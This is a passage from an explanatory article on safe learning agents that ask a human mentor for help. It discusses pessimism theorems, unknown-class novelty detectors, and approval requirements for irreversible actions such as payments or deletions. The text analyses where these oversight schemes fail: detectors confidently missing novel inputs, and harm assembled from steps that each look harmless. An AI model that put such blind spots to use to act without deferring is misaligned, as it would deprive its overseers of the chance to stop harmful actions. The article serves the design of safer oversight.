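where μ is the true environment, w(μ) is the probability that the agent gave it at the start, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause E, so the theorem is useful only with a mentor who would avoid it.

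The proof uses a copy of the true environment in which all reward stops permanently once E happens. Until then, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model, so observations cannot make it less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that leads to E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers, even if nobody has described E to it in advance.

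The product $c_E \, w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of this copy. If it is 1 in 1,000, a β of 0.9999 gives a guarantee of 90%, while a β of 0.999 gives no guarantee. The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the list. If it isn't, w(μ) is zero and the theorem does not apply. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every environment that a computer program could simulate, but no real computer could then do the calculation. They also suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would raise the probability of the true model if it is on the list.

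*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to an agent that imitates a trusted person, under the principle "Don't do anything I might never do". It cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, the cubed probabilities of one such imitator asking for help at each step have a finite sum. Its probability of asking is therefore 10% or more at only finitely many steps.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can learn safely in an unlimited range of states, some of them irreversible, if it can ask a mentor and transfer the answers to similar states. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, an agent that asked 100 questions in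 10,000 steps would ask 1,000 in a million. The proof depends on measuring similarity in a way that matters for safety. If two states look alike to the agent but require different actions, transferring an answer between them could cause the mistake it was meant to prevent.

The stopping rule by Goel and colleagues likewise starts from a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. They extend it to experts outside the set, with guarantees that weaken gradually, rather than fail completely, as the best candidate fits the expert less well. However, the rule still needs recordings of the expert in the new environment.

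### Can an unknown class replace the missing hypothesis?

If the true environment may be absent from the list, a designer could add a hypothesis called "something else", under which every action earns nothing. A fixed catch-all like this cannot make the agent defer only in novel situations. Suppose β is 95%. If "something else" always has a probability above 5%, the other models' probabilities can never add up to 95%, so the agent must include it. Every plan then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent defers at every step. If its probability is always below 5%, the agent may leave it out even when all the other models are wrong.

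A learned unknown class provides a probability of "unknown" that changes with the input. The agent would then defer whenever this probability rose above 5%, as the designer wants for inputs that resemble the training outliers. But in the earlier example with known inputs around 0 and outliers around 6, an ideal network gave the novel input at −6 a probability of "unknown" below 1 in 10²³. No practical choice of β would make the agent defer on that input.

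The designer no longer has to assume that the agent's list of environments includes the true one, but must assume instead that every dangerous novelty resembles the training outliers more than it resembles familiar situations. This may be the more reasonable assumption for a machine that meets the same few disturbances repeatedly, but it is hard to see why it would hold for an agent that works in many different places.

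The proof also relies on the copy of the true environment staying on the list because it predicts each observation correctly. An unknown class only scores the current input and predicts no observations, so the probability of "unknown" may not rise even if the agent's other models make bad predictions for a hundred steps in a row. A separate running measure of prediction error could detect this, but only after the agent had already acted.

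### Reducing the misses and their cost

The mentor's answers can serve as new training examples, so that the outliers increasingly come from the agent's actual surroundings. The robot experiment by Karli and colleagues suggests that such variety helps. But the agent only gets answers where it asks, so they don't correct its blind spots. Asking some questions at random is a good way to find common blind spots, but a poor way to find rare ones. If the agent in the earlier calculation also asked on 1% of the steps where it would otherwise act alone, it would ask about 950 more questions. It would then have about a 10% chance of asking at least once about a missed kind of situation that occurs ten times, and a 95% chance if the situation occurs 300 times.

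A second detector can catch some of what the first one misses. If each misses 40% of novel steps independently, only 16% get past both, but the number of needless questions nearly doubles, from 4,995 to about 9,740. If both detectors use the same features, they may miss the same 40 steps. The second should therefore use different evidence, such as raw observations or a comparison between what the agent predicted and what happened. Results from YRC-Bench support using raw observations, at least for ask policies trained by reward.

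Designers can also make the agent more cautious where mistakes are more harmful. Under Chow's rule, if one mistake is as bad as asking 1,000 questions, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. This helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confident about a novel input. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard, though the car needs the skill to pull over safely on ice.

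A designer can require approval for every irreversible action, such as a payment or deletion, even when the agent notices nothing new. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 steps involve such actions, and 5 of these are among the 40 missed novelties. Requiring approval for all 200 adds at most 200 questions, about 4% more, and sends all five to the mentor. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents be able to ask about unresolved requirements before taking actions that depend on them.

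This remedy requires a list of irreversible actions, and the list may be incomplete. Harm can also result from a series of steps that each look harmless. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor would never take those actions. An approval request should therefore describe the plan the action belongs to, so the mentor can judge more than the next step.
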